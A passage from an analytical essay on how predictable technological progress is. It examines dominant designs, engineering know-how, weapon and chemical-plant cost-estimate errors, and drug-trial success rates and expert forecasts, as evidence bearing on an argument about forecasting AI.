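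Total cost is also easier to forecast than the cost of each part, because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose a machine has ten parts, each estimated to cost $10 million with a typical error of 30%. If the errors are independent, the typical error on the total is 30% divided by √10, or about 9.5%. But if one cause, such as a shortage of skilled welders, affects every part equally, the error on the total stays at 30%. Completion dates benefit less from this cancellation, because the machine can't be finished until its last part arrives. If each of the ten parts has an independent 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all of them do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

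*The Process of Innovation* (Pavitt, 2003) summarises Surya Mahdi's classification of methods of technological search by three factors: how far people can split a problem into simpler tasks, how well they understand cause and effect, and how much it costs to try a possible solution. Only the second concerns known principles, so a team with poor theory may still make steady progress if it can split up the problem and test solutions cheaply.

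Engineers cannot learn how parts will behave together by testing them separately. Kline and Rosenberg point out that the designers of a new aircraft, power plant or computer have to check the stability of the whole system once the new components are connected. For the same reason, Pavitt argues that a firm that buys its components from others still needs to know a good deal about how they work. Complex systems have unforeseen consequences, and some components improve faster than others.

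### Settling on a common design

Engineers in a young industry often disagree about what the product should look like. Between 1905 and 1909, the Ford Motor Company sold cars with five different engines, ranging from two to six cylinders. It then settled on the Model T and made about 15 million. Utterback gives this example in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*, which sets out a model he developed with William Abernathy in the 1970s.

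They divided the life of a manufactured product into three phases. In the fluid phase, firms offer very different products and change them often. They face "target uncertainty", because they don't yet know what customers will want, and "technical uncertainty", because they don't know which research will pay off. In the transitional phase, customers and makers gain experience, and one design begins to win. The specific phase starts when other firms have to conform to this "dominant design". Firms then compete mainly on price, and their factories are so closely fitted to the design that even small changes are expensive, which is partly why products become predictable.

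The electric light bulb followed this course. Its main innovations, including the tungsten filament, were in place by 1909. From then until 1955, manufacturers improved the bulb in small steps. The price of a 60-watt bulb fell from $1.60 to $0.20, even without adjusting for inflation, and its light output rose by 175%.

In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti distinguished routine, or "normal", design from radical design. In normal design, engineers know from the outset how the device works and how its parts are usually arranged, and they expect it to work if they do the job properly. In radical design, they don't know the right arrangement and may not know how the device should work at all. In the 1930s, designing an aircraft piston engine was normal design, while Frank Whittle's work on the turbojet was radical design. Both kinds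 of work were engineering within known physics, so premise 2, as it stands, wrongly implies that forecasts about them were equally reliable.

Engineers doing normal design also share an idea of what counts as an improvement. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter called the resulting paths of improvement "natural trajectories". Their example was the DC-3 airliner of the 1930s, a metal aircraft with a low wing and piston engines, whose design other makers spent two decades enlarging and refining. The economist Giovanni Dosi (1982) compared such a path to how scientists solve puzzles within an accepted theory. Microchip designers, for example, have long aimed for more components per chip, higher speed and a lower cost per unit of memory. A forecaster who knows the path can predict the direction of the next improvement, but not necessarily when it will come.

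A dominant design is hard to use for prediction because it is easier to identify in hindsight than in advance. A forecaster in 1905 had to guess which of the competing cars would win. Utterback reports George White's suggestion that people can recognise dominant designs early by qualities such as removing a basic technical limit or opening new markets. But nobody can be sure that a design will open new markets until it has done so.

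Firms may also take more technical risks once they know what customers want. Utterback expects them to spend more on advanced research during the transitional phase for this reason. Technical surprises could then become more common for a while, even as the market becomes easier to predict.

A new technology from outside can also replace an established design. According to Utterback, no major innovation entered commercial aircraft design between 1936 and the arrival of jets in the 1950s. Over that period, refinements to the DC-3's design cut operating costs per passenger-mile by another 50%. An expert on piston airliners could have forecast each new model well during those years and still failed to foresee the jet.

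### Barriers and breakthroughs

Robert Ayres, a physicist who turned to economics, made such interruptions central to his account in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (1987). He argues that technologies improve fairly predictably for periods but run into barriers from time to time. For Ayres, a technology's life cycle begins with a breakthrough that opens new opportunities and ends at the next major barrier. Research brings large returns at first, then smaller ones as engineers use up the opportunities. A barrier may be a gap in knowledge, a material that is too weak or a tool that is not precise enough. Seventeenth-century scientists, for example, knew that navigators needed a clock that would keep time on a moving ship. According to Ayres, the solution had to wait for good spring steel, which became easy to make only after Benjamin Huntsman developed a new process in the 1740s.

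Ayres thought that breakthroughs were not random and that informed people can see major opportunities coming. As evidence, he cited coincidences such as Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filing papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. He admitted that the exact timing is very difficult to predict. His list of the most active fields of 1987 included artificial intelligence, which lost much of its funding within a few years and did not boom again until the 2010s.

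Physical limits can invalidate a forecast that extrapolates past progress. Kline and Rosenberg report that a long series of small improvements cut the coal American power stations burned per kilowatt-hour from 7 pounds in 1910 to less than 0.9 pounds in the 1960s. Extrapolating that rate for another fifty years gives about 0.12 pounds, which is impossible because a pound of good coal contains only about 3.7 kilowatt-hours of energy, so even a perfect plant would need nearly 0.3 pounds. Improvement stopped well before that limit because hotter, higher-pressure steam damaged the available alloys, and the average American coal plant still burns about a pound per kilowatt-hour. Basic physics was enough to rule out the extrapolation, but predicting where progress would stop required knowledge of metals and of what utilities would pay for them.

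### When practice comes before theory

Premise 2 also assumes that the principles come first and the engineering follows. Kline and Rosenberg attack this view, which they call the "linear model": research leads to development, then production, then marketing. *Linear model of innovation*, an online note, says that hardly anyone held the model as firmly as its many critics imply, but the claim this argument is meant to support does rely on the assumption.

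Kline and Rosenberg argue that most innovations start with a design. The designers use what they already know, and turn to research only when neither their own knowledge nor other people's is enough. They then change the design, often many times, in response to tests and customers. Sometimes the engineering leads to the science. Edison had to pay a mathematician to analyse the parallel circuits in his lighting system. In the mid-1980s, Kline and Rosenberg wrote that nobody had an acceptable analysis of how a bicycle and its rider stay upright, although people had been building and improving bicycles for a century.

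The steam engine is the best-known case. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first theory of heat engines in 1824. Nelson notes that Carnot and his successors were partly trying to understand engines that already worked. Theory also contributed to practice, though. Nelson traces James Watt's great improvement, the separate condenser, to Joseph Black's research on latent heat, although Watt later wrote that Black's theory had not suggested it to him.

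The steam engine shows that science doesn't always come first, but it is consistent with the claim that mature technologies are easier to predict. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged many customers a third of the value of the coal their engines saved compared with Newcomen's. They staked their income on their engines' performance decades before Carnot published his theory of heat engines. They could do so because they had built and measured many engines, which suggests that tested know-how can make work predictable without a theory.

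Engineering may narrow the range of outcomes because engineers rely on knowledge and designs that have already been tested. Pavitt quotes the historian Edward Constant, who argued that engineers come to trust knowledge because it has worked in a huge number of devices. Kline and Rosenberg say that where science cannot predict, the best source for a new design is usually an old one that succeeded. Vincenti studied how, from 1916, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested dozens of model propellers in a wind tunnel at Stanford University because no theory was accurate enough for designers to rely on. They changed the shape systematically from one model to the next, so aircraft designers could then estimate the performance of a propeller that nobody had built, provided that its shape lay within the range tested.

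Outside that range, know-how is much less useful. Kline and Rosenberg observe that engineers had no good theory of combustion, so the designers of power-station boilers stayed close to earlier designs, and combustion chambers for new jet engines were slow and very expensive to develop. The outcome can be worse, as it was for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which opened in July 1940 with a deck far more slender for its length than those of earlier suspension bridges. The engineers had correctly calculated that the deck could bear the weight of traffic and the steady push of the wind, but four months later a moderate gale twisted it until it broke up. They had allowed a safety margin for every force they considered, but neither their theory nor their experience with stiffer bridges had led them to consider the force that twisted the deck.

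Premise 2 is therefore more plausible if it refers to "tested knowledge" instead of "known principles". Tested knowledge may be a theory, a table of measurements or long experience with similar machines. Engineers can forecast well when the next design stays close to existing, tested designs. A good theory lets them forecast further from those designs, as Tsiolkovsky's equation did for rockets. On this version of the premise, industrial production helps engineers forecast because it gives them a lot of experience, but that experience is much less useful when the design changes radically.

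Someone defending premise 4 would then have to show both that AI lacks a theory and that developers' experience with existing systems is a poor guide to the next ones.

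## Cost and schedule forecasts in development projects

Premise 3 is that forecast errors shrink from stage to stage. If engineers forecast best when they stay close to tested designs, a project that uses mostly existing parts should also come closer to its estimate than one built around untried ideas. Comparing old cost estimates with actual costs tests both predictions. Many of the early studies come from RAND, which had to rely on such estimates when advising the Air Force.

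### Ambitious and modest weapons

Marshall and Meckling compared the earliest and latest available estimates of production cost for 22 fighters, bombers, cargo and tanker aircraft, and missiles. Before any adjustment, the latest estimate averaged 6.5 times the earliest. Inflation caused some of the increase, and smaller orders caused more. The cost per weapon falls as a factory makes more of them, so it is higher when the armed forces buy fewer than planned. Two RAND analysts, Eugene Brussell and Robert Summers, separately adjusted the figures for both effects. The average ratio fell to 3.2 in Brussell's version and 2.4 in Summers's. For the missile with the largest increase, the ratio fell from 57.6 to 14.7 in Brussell's version and 6.4 in Summers's, which shows how much the adjustments depended on judgment.

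Those mean factors correspond to latest costs 220% and 140% above the early estimates. In their text, Marshall and Meckling give the excess as 240 to 300%, apparently because they treated the factors themselves as percentage increases.

They then asked technical experts to rate the technological advance each project had sought. The table gives Brussell's figure first and Summers's second. The relative spread, calculated for this report, is the standard deviation of the individual factors divided by their mean.

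| Technological advance | Projects | Mean cost factor | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3 and 1.4 | 21% and 33% |
| Medium | 6 | 1.8 and 1.7 | 39% and 51% |
| Large | 10 | 5.0 and 3.4 | 90% and 72% |
| Large, without three late estimates | 7 | 6.7 and 4.4 | 66% and 50% |

Leaving out the three ambitious projects whose first estimates were made late raises the average error for large advances but lowers the relative spread, because the group no longer mixes early and late estimates. In Summers's version, the spread is then about the same as for medium advances. The figures strongly suggest that bias grows with ambition. They also suggest that small advances have less spread than the rest, though the small advances include only six projects.

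Cargo and tanker aircraft had a mean factor of 1.2 in both versions, compared with 6.4 and 4.1 for missiles. Other aircraft had already exceeded the speed and range that the cargo aircraft needed, whereas the missiles relied on new guidance and often on new propulsion. But Marshall and Meckling point out that commercial competition also kept big overruns out of their sample, since the Air Force developed only cargo aircraft that were roughly competitive with commercial ones.

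Schedules slipped as well. For ten of the projects, Marshall and Meckling could compare the date the weapon entered service with an early forecast. The delays ranged from about four months to five years and averaged two years. On average, development took 1.5 times as long as planned. They checked that none of the ten had slipped because the government spent less on development than planned. They say that less ambitious projects had more accurate schedules too, but give no breakdown.

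The ratings of technological advance could exaggerate the result because the experts gave them after the projects were well under way or finished. Someone who knows that a missile cost seven times its estimate may be more inclined to call it a large advance. Incentives could also have contributed to the result, because a low bid for a modified cargo aircraft is easier to challenge than a low bid for a missile unlike any before it.

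### How ignorance can make estimates too low

Marshall and Meckling thought incentives explained the optimism, but with weapons technology changing so fast, they were still puzzled that so much of the error was bias rather than scatter. *A Methodology for Cost Factor Comparison and Prediction* (Harman and Henrichsen, 1970) reports an explanation from Summers that doesn't require anyone to bid dishonestly. A project team starts with the design that looks cheapest among those that might do the job, then moves to more expensive ones through trial and error.

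Suppose a team has three designs, each of which would actually cost $100 million, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. If the technology is familiar, the estimates might be $90 million, $100 million and $110 million, and the chosen design would cost about 1.1 times its estimate. If the technology is unfamiliar, the estimates might be $50 million, $100 million and $150 million, and the chosen design would cost twice its estimate. The estimates are right on average in both cases, but the estimate for the chosen design is too low, and the error is larger when the estimators know less.

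If much of the bias arises this way, a fall in bias can be a sign of learning as well as of better incentives. The same mechanism would also explain why bias and spread rose together in the weapons data.

### Separating ambition from time remaining

An ambitious project often takes longer than a modest one, so its early estimates also look further ahead. To separate the two influences, Summers used several estimates from the same project. Summers (1965), in *Cost estimates as predictors of actual weapon costs*, analysed 68 estimates from 22 weapon systems. Harman and Henrichsen give his fitted equation as

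*F* = 11.9 × exp[0.097*t* − 0.032*tA* − 0.311*A* + 0.015*A*² + 0.008*L* − 0.075(*T* − 1940)].

Here *F* is the cost factor and exp means *e* raised to the power in brackets. *A* is RAND engineers' rating of the technological advance, which ranged from 5 to 16 in this sample. *L* is the length of the development programme, *t* is the fraction of that length that had passed when the estimate was made, and *T* is the calendar year.

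According to the equation, estimates improve as a project proceeds, and they improve most for ambitious projects. Between the start and end of development, the predicted cost factor falls by 6% for a project rated 5 and by 34% for one rated 16. This fits premise 3, but the term that produces the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

The equation also allows the comparison at a fixed forecast horizon. Suppose two projects are rated 12, have estimates from the same year and have 40 months to go, but one is just starting and the other is halfway through its 80 months. If *L* is in months, as in Harman and Henrichsen's own model, the predicted factor is about 19% *higher* for the half-finished project. At face value this counts against premise 3, but the half-finished project may have the worse estimate because long projects tend to be troubled ones. Nobody knows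 a project's length until it ends, and unexpected problems make it both longer and more expensive.

Harman and Henrichsen found other oddities in the equation. The predicted bias falls as the technological advance rises to about 11, and only then starts to increase. The equation also implies that by some point in the 1960s estimators would be overestimating costs, and by more each year.

They therefore fitted simpler equations to Summers's data and to a new set of weapons from the 1960s. In one of them,

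ln *F* = ln *a* + *bM* + *cA*,

*M*, the forecast horizon, is the number of months between the estimate and the first delivery for use. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* come from the data. The table shows what their results for aircraft and missiles imply for two changes, each with the other quantity held constant.

| Sample | Estimates | Effect on cost factor of 36 more months to delivery | Effect of 10 more points of technological advance |
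|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 55 | +57% | +16% |
| 1960s | 21 | −2% | +68% |
| Both | 76 | +42% | +39% |

The horizon mattered in the 1950s and technological advance mattered in the 1960s, while the other two effects, 16% and −2%, are too small to distinguish from no effect. The difference between the two decades was not statistically significant at the 5% level, so this contrast deserves little weight. In the combined sample, both the horizon and technological advance matter, which is the best evidence in these data that ambitious projects are harder to forecast even when the horizon is the same. The evidence is still modest, because many of the estimates come from the same projects and only a few people supplied the ratings for the 1960s.

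The equation describes bias. The variation it leaves unexplained measures spread, which was a factor of about 1.6 in either direction in the 1950s and about 1.2 in the 1960s. But the 1950s data include some guesses made before a design had taken shape, whereas the researchers tried to start the 1960s data when the Defense Department approved development. The method also assumes that the spread of percentage errors is the same at every level of ambition, so it cannot show whether ambition increases spread.

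Harman and Henrichsen worked through the example of a new fighter with an estimated cost of 1 billion dollars, rated 12 for technological advance, with 42 months to go. Their preferred equation for 1960s aircraft gives a corrected estimate of 1.29 billion, with a range of 1.13 to 1.48 billion for one standard error either way. Another equation gives 1.52 billion, which is outside that range. Analysts can use past data to correct for bias, but the size of the correction depends on which equation they choose.

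Using average values of *M* and *A* for each decade, the typical cost factor fell from about 1.4 in the 1950s to 1.2 in the 1960s. Projects in the 1960s were shorter and less ambitious, with an average rating of 8.9 instead of 12.2, so the drop does not mean that estimators had improved. *Acquisition Cost Experience and Predictability* (Harman, 1971) found essentially no net change between the decades for comparable projects.

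### Later missiles, and development compared with production

Marshall and Meckling expected cost estimates for a second generation of missiles to be about as accurate as those for fighters and bombers, since missile technology would no longer be so new. *System Acquisition Strategies* (Perry, Smith and colleagues, 1971) lists cost factors for the 1960s that fit this forecast. The Pershing, a battlefield missile, had factors between 1.01 and 1.12, depending on the version and the date of the estimate. The F-111, an Air Force aircraft developed in the same decade, had factors between 1.4 and 2.1. These are only a few cases, but they show missiles moving from the worst forecasts to some of the best within about ten years.

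Perry and colleagues also report that total programme costs in the 1960s rose by about 40% on average, while development costs alone seem to have risen by 50 to 100% on the same projects. Production costs must therefore have risen by less than development costs. The forecasts of development costs were worse even though development comes before production, so estimators at the start of a project were looking less far ahead.

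The evidence is weakened because Perry and colleagues found it difficult or impossible in most cases to get an accurate account of development spending. Some of what the services recorded as production spending paid for fixing unfinished designs. Marshall and Meckling, who made the same comparison for the 1950s, found much the same errors in development and production costs.

Schedules in the 1960s slipped by about 15% on average, much less than in Marshall and Meckling's ten cases. The results for performance were less reassuring. Most weapons in the 1950s sample fell a little short in range, accuracy or reliability, though the shortfalls were usually small compared with the cost increases. Perry and colleagues report that a typical weapon of the 1960s was likely to differ from its original specification by 30 or 40%.

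### Readiness levels as predictors

A technology readiness level recorded before a project starts cannot be adjusted later to fit the outcome, as ratings of technological advance might be. In *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk, and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2008) used readiness levels to study delays in past space projects. Projects that started with less mature technology tended to have longer delays relative to their planned length. GAO has reported a similar pattern in American weapons programmes, where immature technology at the start of development tends to go with larger cost increases and longer delays.

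These comparisons are between projects, so they are evidence about whether ambitious projects are harder to forecast, but they don't show that forecasts for a given project improve as its technology matures. They also don't fully remove the effect of the forecast horizon, because projects with immature technology probably have longer planned schedules. Measuring the delay as a share of the planned time helps only if delays grow in proportion to the planned time.

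Dubos and colleagues proposed curves to help managers choose how much spare time to allow at each readiness level. A schedule that allows only for the average delay will often be too short.

A single readiness level for a whole project can hide an immature component. Suppose a spacecraft has nine components at level 8 and one at level 3. The average is 7.5, which looks mature, but the spacecraft cannot fly until the level 3 component is ready.

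### Successive estimates for chemical plants

Many firms outside the weapons business estimate costs at set points in a project, so their records show more directly how errors change over time. For *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) obtained confidential records from 34 companies on chemical, oil and minerals plants, most of which were the first of their kind. The cost analysis covered 106 estimates for 40 plants.

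The researchers removed the effects of inflation, strikes, bad weather, regulations introduced after the estimate, and decisions by the owner to change the plant's size or products. They kept the effects of design changes needed to get the plant to work. The table shows how the errors changed from one estimate to the next.

| Time of the estimate | Average estimate as a share of actual cost | Relative spread |
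|---|---|---|
| During research and development | 49% | 46% |
| Between research and the preliminary estimate | 62% | 36% |
| Preliminary estimate, once the firm has defined the project | 78% | 19% |
| Budget estimate, during engineering design | 83% | 14% |
| Final estimate, with the design nearly complete | 93% | 9% |

Both bias and spread shrink at every step, consistent with premise 3. Some of the later narrowing occurs because part of the cost is already known by the final estimate, when the firm has signed contracts and construction is under way. But known costs can't explain much of the improvement up to the preliminary estimate, by which point the relative spread has already fallen from 46% to 19%. The firm has not yet paid for the full engineering design or the plant by then, and the figures generally leave out the cost of research.

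The forecast horizon also shortened from one estimate to the next, so the table does not isolate the effect of stage. But plants were still far from completion at the preliminary estimate. Engineering, construction and start-up took an average of 20, 24 and 7 months, with some overlap. The rows also cover somewhat different sets of plants, since firms supplied fewer than three estimates per plant on average.

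The industry's convention was that an estimate made during research might be wrong by 40% in either direction and a final one by 5%. The main mistake was to assume that overestimates and underestimates would balance. Writers disagreed about whether a range should contain every estimate or only 80, 90 or 95% of them, but by any of these standards 40% was also too narrow for the earliest estimates, even after correcting for their bias.

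Merrow and colleagues found that cost errors varied mostly with how far a plant departed from earlier ones, how complex it was, and how thoroughly the firm had defined the project and its site. They had suspected that new environmental and safety rules were a major cause of error in the 1970s, but they write that they were "almost completely wrong", because estimators had anticipated most of the changes.

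That list supports the idea that tested knowledge improves forecasts, but much of the knowledge has little to do with science. To define a project, a firm has to learn about such things as the soil and water at the site and the local environmental requirements. A firm that understood its chemistry perfectly could still produce a poor estimate because it had not chosen a site. Merrow, Chapel and Worthing (1979) had already found, in *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies*, that how well a project was defined and how innovative it was were common causes of error across several types of project.

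The plants' performance was much harder to forecast than their final cost. The last cost estimates had only small errors, but more than half of the plants in the study missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up. The main causes were again new technology and the need to handle solid materials. Engineers usually don't discover the design problems they missed on paper until they try to run the plant.

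### Why weapons estimates narrowed less

Later figures for weapons look less favourable to premise 3. In *An Analysis of Weapon System Cost Growth*, Drezner, Jarvaise and colleagues (1993) used official reports on 197 major American programmes up to December 1990. They corrected for inflation and for changes in the number of weapons ordered, and gave larger programmes more weight. Costs rose by an average of about 20% over estimates made at the planning stage. They also rose by about 20% over estimates made at the start of full development, so the extra stage of work had not reduced the average overrun. The average rise over estimates made at the start of production was about 2%.

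The drop to 2% may be less reliable than it looks, because Drezner and colleagues also write that the bias lasts well into production. They consistently report that the spread hardly narrowed from one milestone to the next. This is surprising because the government had already spent the development money by the start of production, which alone should have made the total easier to forecast.

The results probably differ from those for chemical plants partly because Merrow and colleagues removed the effects of owners changing their minds, while Drezner and colleagues did not. Armed forces often ask for better performance while a weapon is in development or even in production, and the extra cost then counts as a forecast error. Engineers may well have become better at predicting the cost of a given design, but this would have helped governments less in predicting their final bill, because the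 design could still change.

Drezner and colleagues also found that cost growth had stayed around 20% since the mid-1960s, despite repeated reforms. Programmes begun in the 1980s appeared to do better, but almost entirely because they were too young for problems to have accumulated. Three decades of building missiles and jet aircraft had therefore not made the next weapon's cost noticeably easier to forecast. This is compatible with the improvement between early and later missiles if each new generation of weapons adds enough untested technology to offset what engineers learned from the previous one. Drezner and colleagues could not confirm that explanation, because no single factor accounted for much of the variation in their data.

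## Success and failure in drug development

A cost factor measures how far off an estimate was, but not whether anyone could have predicted that a project would fail altogether. Drug development is a good field for studying whether failure can be predicted, because each project either succeeds or fails, and most fail. Regulators also require much the same sequence of tests for every drug, so the stages are comparable across projects.

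### The phases and how many drugs pass them

*Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung* describes the three phases in which companies test a drug on people, after tests on cells and animals. In phase I, a small number of people, usually healthy volunteers, take increasing doses so researchers can see whether the drug is safe. In phase II, researchers run small trials on patients with the disease to find out whether the drug works and at what dose. In phase III, they repeat the test on larger groups. If the results are good, the company applies to a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, for permission to sell the drug.

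*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives success rates for 2014 to 2023 from the commercial database Biomedtracker, covering 10,954 programmes that each tested one drug for one disease. Of the programmes in phase I, 47.3% went on to phase II. Of those in phase II, 28.0% went on to phase III, and 55.0% of those in phase III went on to an application for approval. Regulators approved 91.8% of applications. Multiplying the four rates gives a programme entering phase I a 6.7% chance of approval. Earlier analyses of the same database put the chance at 10.4% in 2014, 9.6% in 2016 and 7.9% in 2021.

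Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, used records of more than 21,000 compounds and found a 13.8% chance of approval for 2000 to 2015. Their method explains much of the difference, since the usual method gave 6.9% on the same data. Suppose a database shows 100 programmes in phase II, of which 30 went on to phase III, and another 20 in phase III with no record of phase II. The usual method ignores those 20 and gives a phase II success rate of 30%. Wong and colleagues assumed they had passed phase II, which makes the rate 50 out of 120, or 42%. But when a drug fails in an unrecorded trial, there is no later trial from which to infer the missing one, so this method could make the rate too high by filling in only the missing successes. Wong and colleagues thought their records were fairly complete, however. Multiplying their rates for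 the separate phases would give about 23% instead of 13.8%, so Chancellor's rates are safer for following drugs from phase to phase.

Passing a phase also depends on what the company decides. According to Chancellor, the phase I success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, largely because companies now look for early signs that drugs work and stop weak ones sooner. He also says companies often drop drugs because they see no market for them. Most failures still seem to come from biology, which accounted for about 77% of reported failures in the studies that *Six decades of evidence* reviews.

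### Why uncertainty can rise and fall at once

If a drug has probability *p* of approval, a simple measure of uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*). It is zero when the outcome is certain and peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 50%. It is also the average squared error expected of a forecast that gives the correct probability, counting approval as 1 and failure as 0.

The table applies Chancellor's rates to 1,000 drugs that enter phase I, each tested for one disease. The last column counts the uncertainty of a failed drug as zero, because its outcome is known.

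| Stage the drugs are entering | Drugs left | Chance of approval | Uncertainty for each drug left | Uncertainty averaged over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 1,000 | 6.7% | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Phase II | 473 | 14.1% | 0.121 | 0.057 |
| Phase III | 132 | 50.5% | 0.250 | 0.033 |
| Regulatory review | 73 | 91.8% | 0.075 | 0.005 |

For the drugs still in development, uncertainty quadruples between the start of phase I and the start of phase III. A forecaster who predicts failure for every drug entering phase I will be right 93% of the time. By phase III, most of the drugs that will fail have already failed, and each remaining drug has a roughly even chance of success. Average uncertainty across all 1,000 drugs falls throughout because it includes the growing number that have already failed, whose outcomes are known.

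Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the same measure and give a simpler example. Before two tosses of a fair coin, the chance of getting two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50% and the uncertainty to 4/16. If it is tails, both fall to zero. The average uncertainty after one toss is therefore 2/16, lower than at the start, even though uncertainty rises when the first toss is heads.

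Augenblick and Rabin show that when a forecaster uses new information correctly, uncertainty does not rise on average. The column of falling values in the table is therefore weak evidence for premise 3, that forecast errors shrink from stage to stage. Any series of tests that provided information about the outcome would produce the same pattern, even if no one came to understand the technology better.

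Phases II and III together remove about 83% of the original uncertainty, while phase I removes 8% and regulatory review the remaining 9%, so most of what people learn about a drug's prospects comes from trying it on patients. By the time a regulator reviews the application, the company has tested nearly the same product on the same kind of patient who will use it, and the outcome is fairly predictable. This fits the idea that engineers forecast well when they stay close to what they have already tested.

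The rise in uncertainty among the remaining drugs can't be a result of the forecast horizon, because approval is nearer at each stage. The rise does depend on forecasting final approval. If the forecaster has to predict only whether a drug will pass its current stage, the uncertainty is 0.249 in phase I, 0.202 in phase II, 0.248 in phase III and 0.075 at review. On this measure, a phase III trial is about as hard to predict as a phase I trial, despite the earlier work on the drug, so Premise 3 receives little support until review.

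### Studying only the survivors

A historian who studies only successful drugs will get a very different impression. Suppose a forecaster gives every drug, whether it later succeeds or fails, the correct chance of approval from the table. For drugs that are eventually approved, the forecaster's squared error falls from 0.87 at the start of phase I to 0.74 at phase II, 0.25 at phase III and 0.01 at review, which seems to strongly confirm premise 3. For drugs that fail in phase III, the error rises from 0.004 to 0.02 to 0.25 over the same three phases, and the premise looks false.

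Success stories such as the lithium-ion battery can mislead in this way. Each stage brought the battery closer to the market, so a cautious forecast would have looked better and better. The many abandoned battery designs would show the opposite pattern, but few people write histories of them. Long cost records have a similar gap, since they exist mainly for products that people kept making.

Following only the technologies that are still in development creates the opposite problem. An investor who holds shares in companies with drugs entering phase III may wrongly conclude that the field has become less predictable since phase I, because the drugs whose outcomes were easy to predict are no longer in the group. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by following every project from its start, including those that fail.

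Success rates also depend on which drugs reach each phase. *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* points out that each decision to continue or stop changes the mix of drugs that enter the next phase. The 55% rate for phase III applies to drugs that companies continued after seeing their phase II results. A company that ran phase III trials on all its drugs should expect a much lower rate.

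### Knowing the average and picking the winners

A forecaster can know the overall success rate, or base rate, without being able to tell which drugs will succeed. At Chancellor's rates, about 67 of every 1,000 drugs entering phase I would be approved. If the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of 1,000 × 0.067 × 0.933, or about 8 drugs, which is roughly 12% of the expected total. In practice the range should be wider, because drugs based on the same mistaken idea about a disease tend to fail together.

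Changes in the base rate can cause larger forecasting errors than chance. A forecaster who relied on the 10.4% rate published in 2014 would expect 104 approvals from 1,000 drugs instead of 67. Over a longer period, though, failure rates stayed between about 80% and 91%, according to *Six decades of evidence*. *Need for NAMs* collected these rates from 25 publications on drugs that entered trials between 1963 and 2017. Their limited range is some evidence against the harsher reading of the claim about unknown science, that probabilities for undiscovered things are unfounded. Nobody knew what each new compound would do in the human body, but people could still have given useful odds because thousands of similar compounds had already been tested. This is rarely true of a new kind of technology.

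Sorting drugs into groups with different success rates may make approval only slightly more predictable. Wong and colleagues estimated the chance of approval at 10.3% for programmes that used biomarkers (measurable signs such as a gene variant) to choose patients, and 5.5% for those that did not. If the two groups were equal in size, the overall rate would be 7.9% and the uncertainty 0.0728. Knowing each drug's group would reduce the average uncertainty only to 0.0722. Programmes that used biomarkers were nearly twice as likely to succeed, but failure was still by far the more likely outcome in both groups.

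To predict which drugs or trials will succeed, a forecaster needs information about each one. Researchers commonly use two scores to evaluate these forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes, so lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

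In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (2021), Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 cancer specialists to estimate the chance that trials in their own fields would succeed. The average forecast was 34%, and 40% of the trials succeeded, so the specialists knew the base rate fairly well. But their AUC was 0.52, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.29. Answering 34% for every trial would have scored about 0.24, so the specialists made their forecasts worse by trying to distinguish good trials from bad ones. Averaging their forecasts improved the Brier score to 0.25 but lowered the AUC to 0.43.

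The sample was small, with only five trials in each of three specialties, and another experiment gave a better result. In *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, 148 experts on breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma made 1,217 forecasts about 25 trials. Half received a short training course with feedback, which made no clear difference. Brier scores were 0.21 with training and 0.22 without, and AUCs were 0.73 and 0.70. Both groups did significantly better than a constant forecast of 50%.

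People who run trials make a different mistake by being too optimistic about their outcomes. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked lead scientists to forecast the outcomes of their own trials, most of which tested drugs. The table shows their answers for the trials whose outcomes were known.

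| Forecast | Trials | Average forecast | Actual rate | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment will meet its main goal | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| The trial will recruit enough patients | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| The trial will finish on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The lead scientists were too optimistic about whether their treatments would work, but they ranked the trials fairly well. This error is mostly bias, so a funder who knew about it could lower all the forecasts and still use the ranking. The schedule forecasts were much worse, although finishing on time seems more routine than discovering whether a treatment works. A constant forecast of 27%, the usual on-time rate among similar trials, would have scored 0.14. The records needed for a good schedule forecast existed, but the scientists' forecasts were far from what those records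 showed. Only 17% of those invited took part, so the results may not hold for lead scientists in general.

Kimmelman, Mandel and Benjamin (2023) reviewed five studies of this kind in *Predicting clinical trial results*. They concluded that individual experts are often uninformative, but that their forecasts often contain some signal, especially when combined.

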